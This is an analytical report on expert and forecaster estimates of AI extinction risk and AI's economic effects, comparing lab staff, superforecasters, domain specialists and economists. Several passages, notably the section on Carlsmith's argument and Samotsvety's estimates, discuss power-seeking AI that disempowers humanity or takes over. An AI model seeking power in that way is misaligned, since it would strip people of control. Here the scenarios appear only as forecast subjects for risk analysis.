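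According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026), a Czech press report, Palisade acknowledges that it recruited interviewees through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and that safety teams are overrepresented. At the time of the report, it had filmed 22 interviews and published 12. The only interviewee from Anthropic was Jeffrey Ladish, a former employee who is also Palisade's executive director, so the series provides almost no information about Anthropic's current staff.

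The interviews are more useful for showing how people reason about their own position. Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risk. According to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* (2026), an Italian press report, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to distrust what she said because the laboratory pays her. Irving rejected a central premise of the July letter because he thinks companies exaggerate the need for coordination and could stop on their own. Someone who considers catastrophe very likely might therefore have declined to sign.

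Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over the company's contract with the US military. In an interview with Liron Shapira, *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* (2026), he put P(doom) at 25 percent, even though he thinks technical safety research is going better than expected. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is sceptical of such estimates. In a CNN wire story carried by Scripps News (2026), she said that scientific claims must be falsifiable and compared unfalsifiable ones to religious arguments.

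| Person | Position | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Team leader, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Neel Nanda | Researcher, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction, no time limit reported |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction, no time limit reported |
| Alex Turner | Formerly Google DeepMind | 25% | "Doom", no definition or time limit reported |
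| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless, because they refer to different events and the people who gave them were not selected by sampling. The sources also overlap, since Hubinger, Nanda, Phuong and Coxon all signed the July letter. Treating the letter, the interviews and the September statements as separate evidence would count some people two or three times.

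### Who speaks and who stays silent

If worried employees are more willing to speak publicly than their colleagues, public statements can exaggerate how common worry is among staff. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 put the risk of extinction at 10 percent or more. If 20 percent of this group and 1 percent of the others speak publicly, the public will hear from 20 worried employees and 9 others. About 69 percent of the speakers are then worried, compared with 10 percent of the staff. These rates are invented, but the direction is plausible, because employees who dismiss the risk have little reason to talk about it publicly and journalists have little reason to ask them to.

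Some worried employees, on the other hand, may feel unable to speak. In a 2024 letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns (The Hill, 2024). Six of them remained anonymous. In July 2026, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, even with the public support of two of the companies.

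Public statements probably make laboratory staff look more worried than they are on average, because unworried staff have less to say and fewer people ask for their views. But an employee's silence is poor evidence that they are unworried, particularly at a company that discourages public comment. Only an anonymous survey with a high response rate could measure this distortion.

### Leaders

Leaders' statements need separate treatment because a chief executive speaks to investors, regulators and future employees, and others take what they say as the company's position. Amodei's 25 percent is his own estimate but can easily be mistaken for Anthropic's. It also refers to things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters far short of extinction, so it does not show that he is more worried than Hubinger. Axios reports that Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has put the risk as high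 as 20 percent, yet hardly anyone at his company seems to have signed the July letter. This is a good reason not to infer staff's views from their leader's.

Leaders have also signed joint statements. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, tracks how companies talk about extreme risks. Its *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the Center for AI Safety's short public statement on extinction risk, as did a co-founder and a board member. The July 2025 edition lists four signatories from Anthropic's leadership, including Amodei. The signatures show that these leaders accept the risk as real, but not how large they think it is.

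In 2023 Altman urged US lawmakers to introduce licensing and external audits for AI, but by 2025 he was telling them that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He may have come to see the risk as smaller, or he may have changed his mind only about regulation. His statements alone don't show which, because he gave no comparable probability on the two occasions.

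Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher who once led OpenAI's alignment work, joined the company's board in September 2026. He sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). In a stronger prediction quoted by Axios, he expects a permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. Converting that conditional prediction into an estimate of catastrophe would require his probability that someone will build superintelligence under those conditions. These are the views of one new board member, and they reveal little about what OpenAI's staff or its other leaders think.

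## Superforecasters and specialists on extinction risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together superforecasters and specialists in AI and other threats. The median superforecaster estimated a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI specialist estimated 3 percent. Neither group changed its estimates much after four months of debate, and the tournament questions resolved since then do not show which estimate deserves more trust.

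### Why skill on short questions may not carry over

People become superforecasters solely on the basis of their forecasting results. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts their share at about 1.5 percent of the volunteers who enter forecasting tournaments. Tournament questions have clear, measurable answers, so forecasters get regular scores and can correct their habits.

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that superforecasters have proved themselves over periods of up to about two years, whereas a 2022 forecast of extinction risk by 2100 covers 78 years. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) called forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of such risks, because feedback comes slowly and good early indicators are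 hard to find. Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock nevertheless helped run the 2022 tournament.

Even the final outcome would provide little evidence about who was right. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 3 percent chance, another gives it 0.38 percent, and humanity survives. Their forecasts implied survival chances of 97 and 99.62 percent, so survival favours the lower extinction forecast by a ratio of only 1.03. An observer who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would then be 50.7 percent confident in the lower one. Reaching a ratio of 20 to one would require more than 100 independent risks of this kind, none of which came to pass. Extinction would favour the higher forecast by about eight to one, but few people would be left to compare the forecasts.

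People who have learned to start from an event's historical frequency and to resist vivid stories may also do better than others on unfamiliar questions. But AI has no history of catastrophes from which to take a frequency. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander noticed that superforecasters and experts gave similar answers where past data were plentiful, as with global warming or the World Health Organization's emergency declarations. Their answers differed on events without precedent, such as engineered pandemics and AI catastrophes.

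### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters. The others were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, climate or biological threats, or in existential risk generally, and typically worked in universities, research laboratories or think tanks. Two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements.

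The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement says 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. No one seems to have tested this, but losing half of the experts could easily have skewed the group that way.

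Participants first made forecasts alone. They then debated in online teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers next merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second debate, after which everyone submitted individual forecasts again. Each team also wrote up its members' main arguments.

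Because the Forecasting Research Institute could not wait until 2100 to pay out prizes, it used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of other experts and superforecasters. Those whose predictions came closest got the best scores. There is some evidence that people who do well at this also make more accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether that extends to forecasts decades ahead. The institute also offered prizes for well-argued explanations.

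### What the two groups predicted

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Its extinction estimates are not directly comparable with those from the AI Impacts surveys, which also cover permanent disempowerment. Nor are its catastrophe estimates, because humanity could recover from such a catastrophe.

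| Median estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, 30 AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, 29 AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The gap was smaller over longer periods. The specialists' median estimate of extinction risk was 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, about 37 times by 2050 and about 8 times by 2100. Part of the disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous.

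A survey after the tournament supports this reading. In the tournament, the superforecasters who answered the survey had given a median of 0.225 percent for extinction by 2100. When the institute asked them to assume AGI by 2070, their median rose to 1 percent for extinction by 2100 and 3 percent for extinction by 2200. The AI specialists' corresponding medians were 2, 6 and 7 percent. The gap therefore fell from about ninefold to a little over twofold when both groups assumed AGI and looked ahead to 2200. Only 21 to 23 specialists answered, and the survey did not define extinction precisely, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

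Superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 a 4 percent chance, almost twice the chance they gave an AI catastrophe, but they considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Alexander suggests this is because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. Superforecasters and specialists both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, or assign 100 new researchers. The one exception was in the closing survey, where superforecasters put nuclear risk first when dividing a hypothetical $50 billion in a world with no existing efforts to reduce these risks.

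The experts as a whole, including those who did not specialise in AI, were also more pessimistic. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6 percent, compared with 1 percent for the superforecasters. For a catastrophe from any cause, the medians were 20 and 9 percent. In percentage points, the groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear threats, which suggests that some of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is and has little to do with AI.

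### Why months of argument changed few minds

Superforecasters and specialists had good reasons to listen to one another, including money for persuasive arguments. Yet Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in a peer-reviewed paper, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that neither group materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed. A forecast for 2100 carries little risk of embarrassment. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

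The teams' written arguments show that the two sides disagreed on points no forecasting question could settle within four months. Those with low estimates stressed how hard it would be to kill all but 5,000 people. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes do not depend on the wider world. Those with low estimates also pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been wrong before. Those with high estimates replied that an AI able to improve itself could invent weapons nobody has thought of, and that it might need to succeed only once.

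Astral Codex Ten quotes at length from an insider's account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. Many of his fellow superforecasters saw recent progress as the kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand causality, whom he referred to computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal reasoning. McCluskey met no one with substantial expertise in machine learning, but he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants.

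The tournament's format made it a weaker test of persuasion than its length suggests. It had 59 questions, and the organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 of them. One participant commented on the institute's announcement that a single pandemic forecast took about 90 minutes, that feedback often arrived more than a week later, and that the team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Better conditions might not have changed the result much, however, since the institute's later debate between sceptics and worried experts dealt only with AI and still left them far apart. In May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the institute also asked a few tournament forecasters whether they wanted to change their answers, and most did not.

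### How the forecasts had fared by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-run questions had resolved, including four about AI performance. Three of these were about the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

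| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The four outcomes are far from independent, because all of them depended on AI models improving faster than expected. It is therefore safer to treat them as close to a single observation, which would favour the experts by a factor of two to four. Multiplying the four ratios, which assumes independence, would make the outcomes about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'.

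The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only in AI. Specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in the technology they study, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast. This is only a guess, though, because the AI and climate questions involved different specialists.

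Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of the educated public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, which favored these rules.

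The institute divided participants into four groups by their short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. All the correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were close to zero. A modest relationship could still exist, since 38 questions measure skill imprecisely and few of them were about AI. But the result weakens the case for dismissing either the worried or the unworried as poor forecasters.

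More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent. If it happens, it would be strong evidence against the superforecasters' view of AI progress, though it would not show that AGI is likely to kill everyone.

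### The review of Carlsmith's argument

A separate project shows more precisely where superforecasters disagree with a specialist who is worried about AI risk. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the argument into six premises, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the results. Open Philanthropy later paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, $231,000 to have superforecasters assess the report. They first worked alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

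| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It is feasible by 2070 to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive ones that would seek power | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
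| This grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the technology. Their probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42 percent, and his multiply to 21 percent. For the last three, the products are 0.5 percent and 25 percent, respectively. So they thought it fairly likely that people would build systems that are hard to make safe, but very unlikely that the resulting failures would disempower humanity. Presumably they expected people to notice the damage and respond.

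The last premise is partly a question of values. Someone can be sure that machines will permanently take power from humans and still doubt that this is an existential catastrophe, perhaps because they think the machines might build a good future. Carlsmith considered this a philosophical question and saw little reason to defer to forecasters on it. Without the last premise, the superforecasters' probability of disempowerment by 2070 is about 0.5 percent and Carlsmith's is 5.4 percent.

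The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their answers to the separate questions. The medians of those answers need not multiply to the median overall estimate, and people may also underestimate the probability of a conclusion when they reach it in many steps. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes the related criticism that the report considers how a catastrophe could come about rather than what it would take to reach a lasting state of safety. Under the second framing, many things need to go right for safety, so the risk looks higher. On a further question, the superforecasters gave a 6 percent chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070, which they gave a 40 percent chance.

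Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how much to trust their long-range estimates, and he had already known that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He conceded that successful forecasters' greatest advantage may be in how they weigh considerations, which written arguments might not reveal. By then he was further from the superforecasters than the table shows, because within about a year of the report he had raised his estimate from 5 percent to more than 10, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his argument.

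### Samotsvety's higher estimates

Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with a strong record, is much more worried. In September 2022, it estimated a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, provided no other catastrophe comes first (Samotsvety, 2022). It also put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 81 percent. A takeover need not kill anyone, so the 25 percent is not directly comparable with the tournament's 2.13 percent for an AI catastrophe.

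A better comparison comes from the group's discussion of Carlsmith's report. Almost all of the group's forecasters seemed to put the chance of disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5 percent or more, and many put it at 10 percent or more. The Good Judgment superforecasters' answers imply about 0.5 percent for nearly the same event. These two sets of skilled forecasters differ at least tenfold, which is more than the eightfold gap between superforecasters and AI specialists on extinction in the tournament.

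Skilled forecasters therefore do not reliably give low estimates. A commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that Alexander had singled out Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus for their accuracy in his yearly contests, and that both gave higher AI risk estimates than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that community effects could explain the pattern.

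Such effects are hard to rule out. Samotsvety shared its estimates on the Effective Altruism Forum, and made some of them at the request of the FTX Foundation, a philanthropy closely linked to the same movement. Samotsvety's members may be more worried because they have thought about AI for longer, because their friends are worried, or because worry drew them to the group. McCluskey's account suggests how this can happen. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a major topic, that he "mostly forgot" that intelligent people still considered recent progress hype.

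Community ties could also explain much of the gap between experts and superforecasters in the tournament. Suppose everyone who had attended an effective altruism meetup gave higher estimates than everyone who had not. Because 42 percent of experts had attended one, the median expert would sit at the 86th percentile of the non-attenders. The median superforecaster would sit at the 55th. If most people gave low answers and a few gave very high ones, the median expert's estimate could easily be eight times the median superforecaster's, even if non-attenders in the two groups held identical views.

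This is the extreme case, since some attendees surely gave low estimates. The 42 percent also covers all the experts, and the figure for AI specialists alone could differ. Separating the effect of skill from that of community ties would require comparing forecasters with equally good records inside and outside the community, and doing the same for specialists. Even then, the ties could be a result of worry about AI as well as a cause of it.

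### Whom to trust

Superforecasters have shown that they can assign sensible probabilities to uncertain events, and most of them have no career at stake in whether AI is dangerous. Reciprocal scoring also supports the superforecasters' lower estimates, because in both groups the participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of AI specialists on this measure, a group of only five people, the median extinction estimate was 0.24 percent, less than the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and less than a tenth of the figure for all AI specialists.

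There are reasons to discount this evidence. Superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small circle who often discuss forecasting together, so they may already know one another's opinions. Their general advantage over experts is also less certain than its reputation suggests. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* points out that the usually cited study combined one group's forecasts with a purpose-built algorithm and the other's through a thinly traded prediction market. When both groups used prediction markets, they performed about equally well.

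In the specialists' favor, their forecasts were clearly better on the AI questions that have resolved. They may also know arguments that superforecasters encountered only briefly while answering dozens of other questions. But forecasting test scores better does not establish that they are right about extinction, which would require a capable AI to be hostile or careless and to overcome human resistance. If McCluskey's experience was typical, few of these specialists knew much about machine learning. Superforecasters have not been the more cautious group on every AI question since. In a 2026 survey, they expected AI to beat a benchmark based on their own forecasts by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did, although Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* stresses that many thought such a victory would mean little.

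The median of all participants' forecasts on the resolved questions was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason to combine the groups. For extinction, the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of 0.38 and 3 percent is 1.7 percent, while the geometric mean, which differs from each by the same factor, is 1.1 percent. Samotsvety would accept neither figure. Alexander began with an estimate of 33 percent for AI-caused extinction and felt that the tournament had removed his usual excuses for disagreeing with experts. He lowered his estimate to between 20 and 25 percent, and noted that the participants had been just as reluctant to move toward one another's views.

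## Economists and AI professionals answering the same questions

Economists and AI company staff gave very similar answers when researchers asked them the same questions about how fast AI will advance, despite economists' reputation for doubting AI and AI company staff's reputation for overrating it. The groups differed more on how much highly capable AI would change the economy, but even there, views varied more within each group than between the group averages. Most of the evidence comes from the study by Karger and colleagues and from a panel that has answered regular surveys since mid-2025.

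### Recruitment

Karger and colleagues ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026. They contacted 4,866 economists, AI industry staff and AI policy researchers. Of these, 147 finished the survey, and 121 of those met the entry criteria: 69 economists, 27 industry staff and 25 policy researchers. The survey took eight hours on average, and these experts earned $100 an hour. The 38 superforecasters earned $60 an hour, and the 401 members of the American public received a flat $30 or $40.

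Only 2.5 percent of those contacted made it into the final sample, and people willing to spend a working day on such a survey may be unusual. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and had fewer publications in leading journals. Reweighting their answers by experience and continent made little difference. About 2,200 invitations to industry staff produced only 30 completed surveys, and the researchers did not reweight those answers.

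### Three scenarios for 2030

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI is a useful assistant that can write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student, complete half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and unload the dishwasher in some homes. With moderate progress, it can do almost all five-day programming jobs and drive a taxi anywhere a human can, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells. With rapid progress, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and can run a robot in any home or factory.

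Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it. A capability counted only if AI could match humans on cost and reliability. Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match for reality.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
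| AI experts (industry and policy) | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The averages for economists and AI experts differ by about two points or less in every column. Individual answers varied far more within each group. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario less than about 17 percent and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more, and the figures for AI experts were almost identical. These economists seem no more doubtful of the technology than people who work on it.

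The slow scenario also covered any outcome with less progress than it describes, so two people who both gave it 60 percent might have had quite different futures in mind.

### Growth forecasts

Respondents forecast the average annual growth of US gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the economy produces, for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. They first gave an unconditional forecast, which accounts for everything they expect to happen, and then one for each scenario. The table gives the medians.

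| Group | 2025–2029, unconditional | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, unconditional | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups' unconditional forecasts barely differ. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' seemingly cautious forecast of 2.5 percent for the late 2040s with two other long-range forecasts, which were even lower at 1.3 and 1.6 percent.

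If AI progress is rapid, economists expect annual economic growth of 3.5 percent by mid-century, while AI experts expect 5.3 percent. The economy would double in about 20 years at the economists' rate and about 13 at the AI experts' rate. Both rates are far below the growth of around 30 percent a year that some writers on advanced AI have discussed.

The economists' written explanations suggest why they expect only small gains from very capable AI. Many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. Others expected shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population or trade wars to offset part of the gain.

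The AI experts also disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter of them forecast growth of 3.1 percent or less in the rapid scenario, below the median economist's figure, and another quarter forecast 10 percent or more. The medians are uncertain because only 47 AI experts and 64 economists answered this question. The 95 percent confidence interval for the median is 3.5 to 7.0 percent for AI experts and 3.0 to 4.0 percent for economists, so the two overlap slightly.

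Differences between economists and AI experts account for only about 2 percent of the variance in their combined forecasts of unconditional growth in the late 2040s. The standard deviation, which includes each person's own uncertainty, is 2.17 percentage points among economists, 2.29 among AI experts and 2.24 for the two groups combined. If the groups had very different views, the combined spread would be much wider than the spread within each group.

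AI experts expected more disruption as well as more growth. Their median forecast for unemployment in 2050, if AI progressed rapidly, was 8 percent, while the economists' was 6 percent. They expected workers to receive 40 percent of economic output, while economists expected 45 percent, and they predicted a slightly lower median household income. People simply promoting AI would probably have played down its effects on jobs and pay, though nearly half of the AI experts work in policy and have no product to promote.

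The groups were further apart on some policies than on their forecasts. Only 13.7 percent of economists supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 34.6 percent of AI experts and 57.1 percent of the public. Economists predicted that a guarantee would raise labour force participation more than any of the other five policies in the survey, so they must have had other reasons for opposing it, such as cost or how well the jobs would suit people.

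### How the variance decomposition works

Karger and colleagues split the total spread of the forecasts into four parts to find out whether experts disagree mainly about how fast AI will advance or about what capable AI would do to the economy.

The researchers first measured each respondent's uncertainty. For growth and several other outcomes, respondents gave a median and their 10th and 90th percentiles, the values they thought the outcome had a 10 percent chance of falling below and a 10 percent chance of exceeding. They did this once without conditions and once assuming rapid progress. The researchers then fitted a probability distribution to each set of three answers, using a normal distribution, or bell curve, for growth.

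A person's unconditional forecast should be a weighted average of what they expect with rapid progress and what they expect without it. The researchers could therefore calculate what each person expected without rapid progress from their unconditional forecast, their forecast with rapid progress, and the probability they gave to rapid progress. To do this, they merged the slow and moderate scenarios and dropped people whose answers could not be reconciled.

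Now imagine drawing a scenario at random, then a forecaster, then an outcome from that forecaster's distribution. Forecasters who think a scenario likely have a greater chance of being drawn for it. Call the outcome Y, the forecaster I and the scenario R, which is either rapid or not. The total variance is then

Var(Y) = E(Var(Y | R, I)) + E(Var(E(Y | R, I) | R)) + Var(E(Y | R))

where E means the average and the vertical bar means "given". The first term is the uncertainty people still have once they know the scenario. The second is how much their expected outcomes differ within the same scenario, which is disagreement about economic effects. The third exists because the average expected outcome differs between the two scenarios.

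The third term has two parts of its own. Let p be the probability a forecaster gives to rapid progress, and D the difference between the average outcomes in the two scenarios. Then

Var(E(Y | R)) = D² × (average of p(1 − p)) + D² × (variance of p)

The part with p(1 − p) comes from each person's doubt about which scenario will happen. The part with the variance of p comes from disagreement about pace, because people give rapid progress different probabilities.

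In an invented example with two forecasters, Anna gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it does not. Ben gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent if it happens and 2.4 percent if it does not. Each forecaster has a standard deviation of 0.9 points in the rapid scenario and 0.6 in the other. Anna's probability of rapid progress is four times Ben's, so her forecast gets four times the weight in that scenario, and the average there is 7.6 percent. The average in the other scenario is 2.24 percent, so the difference between them, D, is 5.36 points and D² is about 28.7. The variance of p, the probability of rapid progress, is 0.0225. Disagreement about pace therefore contributes about 0.65 to a total variance of 6.05, or 11 percent, while disagreement about effects contributes 3 percent.

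The economists' real forecasts look very different.

| Share of total variance | Anna and Ben | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about effects | 78 in 1,000 | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects | 3% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about pace | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about pace | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

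Most of the variance in the forecasts comes from people being unsure of their own forecasts. Setting that aside, about 98 percent of the economists' disagreement over growth in 2030 is about AI's effects, and 2 percent is about the pace of AI progress. The AI experts' forecasts follow the same pattern. For growth in 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for 31.1 percent of the total variance in their forecasts, and disagreement about pace accounts for 0.4 percent.

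### Tom Cunningham's opposing view

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. Karger and colleagues quote him as writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, forecasters differ mainly because they expect AI to progress at different rates. They differ much less over AI's current economic impact, how quickly businesses will adopt it, or how easily its services can replace those of humans.

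Some of the best-known disagreements come from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Daron Acemoglu, an economist, has estimated that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, based on the limited set of tasks that AI can profitably do soon. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek have reviewed models in which AI automates both production and research, and growth keeps accelerating. The two sides could accept much of the same theory and still make very different forecasts.

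The survey is a fairly direct test of Cunningham's claim, because all respondents had to assume the same scenario. Economists' growth forecasts for 2030 spread out when they assumed rapid progress, whereas his claim implies that they should have converged. The middle half of forecasts ran from 2.0 to 3.0 percent without conditions and from 2.9 to 4.5 percent under rapid progress. Economists who thought rapid progress more likely also gave only slightly higher unconditional growth forecasts.

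One reason for caution about the result is that the slow and moderate scenarios are treated as a single scenario, so disagreement over which is more likely is counted as disagreement about effects. This probably matters little, because the economists' median growth forecasts for 2030 differ by only 0.6 points between slow and moderate progress. Even if half of the economists had been certain of slow progress and half of moderate progress, the split would have produced at most about 4 percent of the total variance, compared with the 16.1 percent attributed to disagreement about effects.

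A more serious limitation is that the scenarios stop in 2030. Someone forecasting growth for the late 2040s also has to guess how AI will develop over the 15 or more years after that. An economist might assume that progress levels off after 2030, while an AI researcher might assume that it continues. That would be a disagreement about AI, but it would show up in the decomposition as one about economics. Such differing assumptions may explain why the gap between economists and AI experts under rapid progress grows from 0.4 points in 2030 to 1.8 in 2050.

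Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have imagined different things even for 2030, since each scenario combined software with robotics. They conclude from the written explanations that most people who departed from the descriptions assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Because these departures were similar, they think the problem had a limited effect.

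The importance of pace also depends on D, the difference people think rapid progress would make. The published shares imply that D was about one percentage point for the economists' 2030 growth forecasts, compared with more than five in the invented example of Anna and Ben. Because D is squared, a given difference in probabilities adds about 30 times as much to disagreement in the invented example. If the economists had all agreed that rapid progress would add 20 percentage points to growth, their existing differences over its probability would have been the main source of disagreement.

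Both conclusions could therefore be right about different people. Most participants in this study expect even very capable AI to have moderate effects, so their forecasts depend little on whether it arrives. Cunningham's account may better fit the public argument between laboratory leaders and sceptics, and Karger and colleagues concede that their sample may not include the most extreme views in the industry. A survey that also specified what AI could do in 2040 and 2050 would better test his view.

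### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A larger project, LEAP, has looked for differences between professions across many more questions. It began in June 2025 and surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys. The panel had 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

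The panel was designed to include people policymakers might consult. More than half of the computer scientists were professors, and 12 members had appeared on *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. Twenty of the industry staff worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

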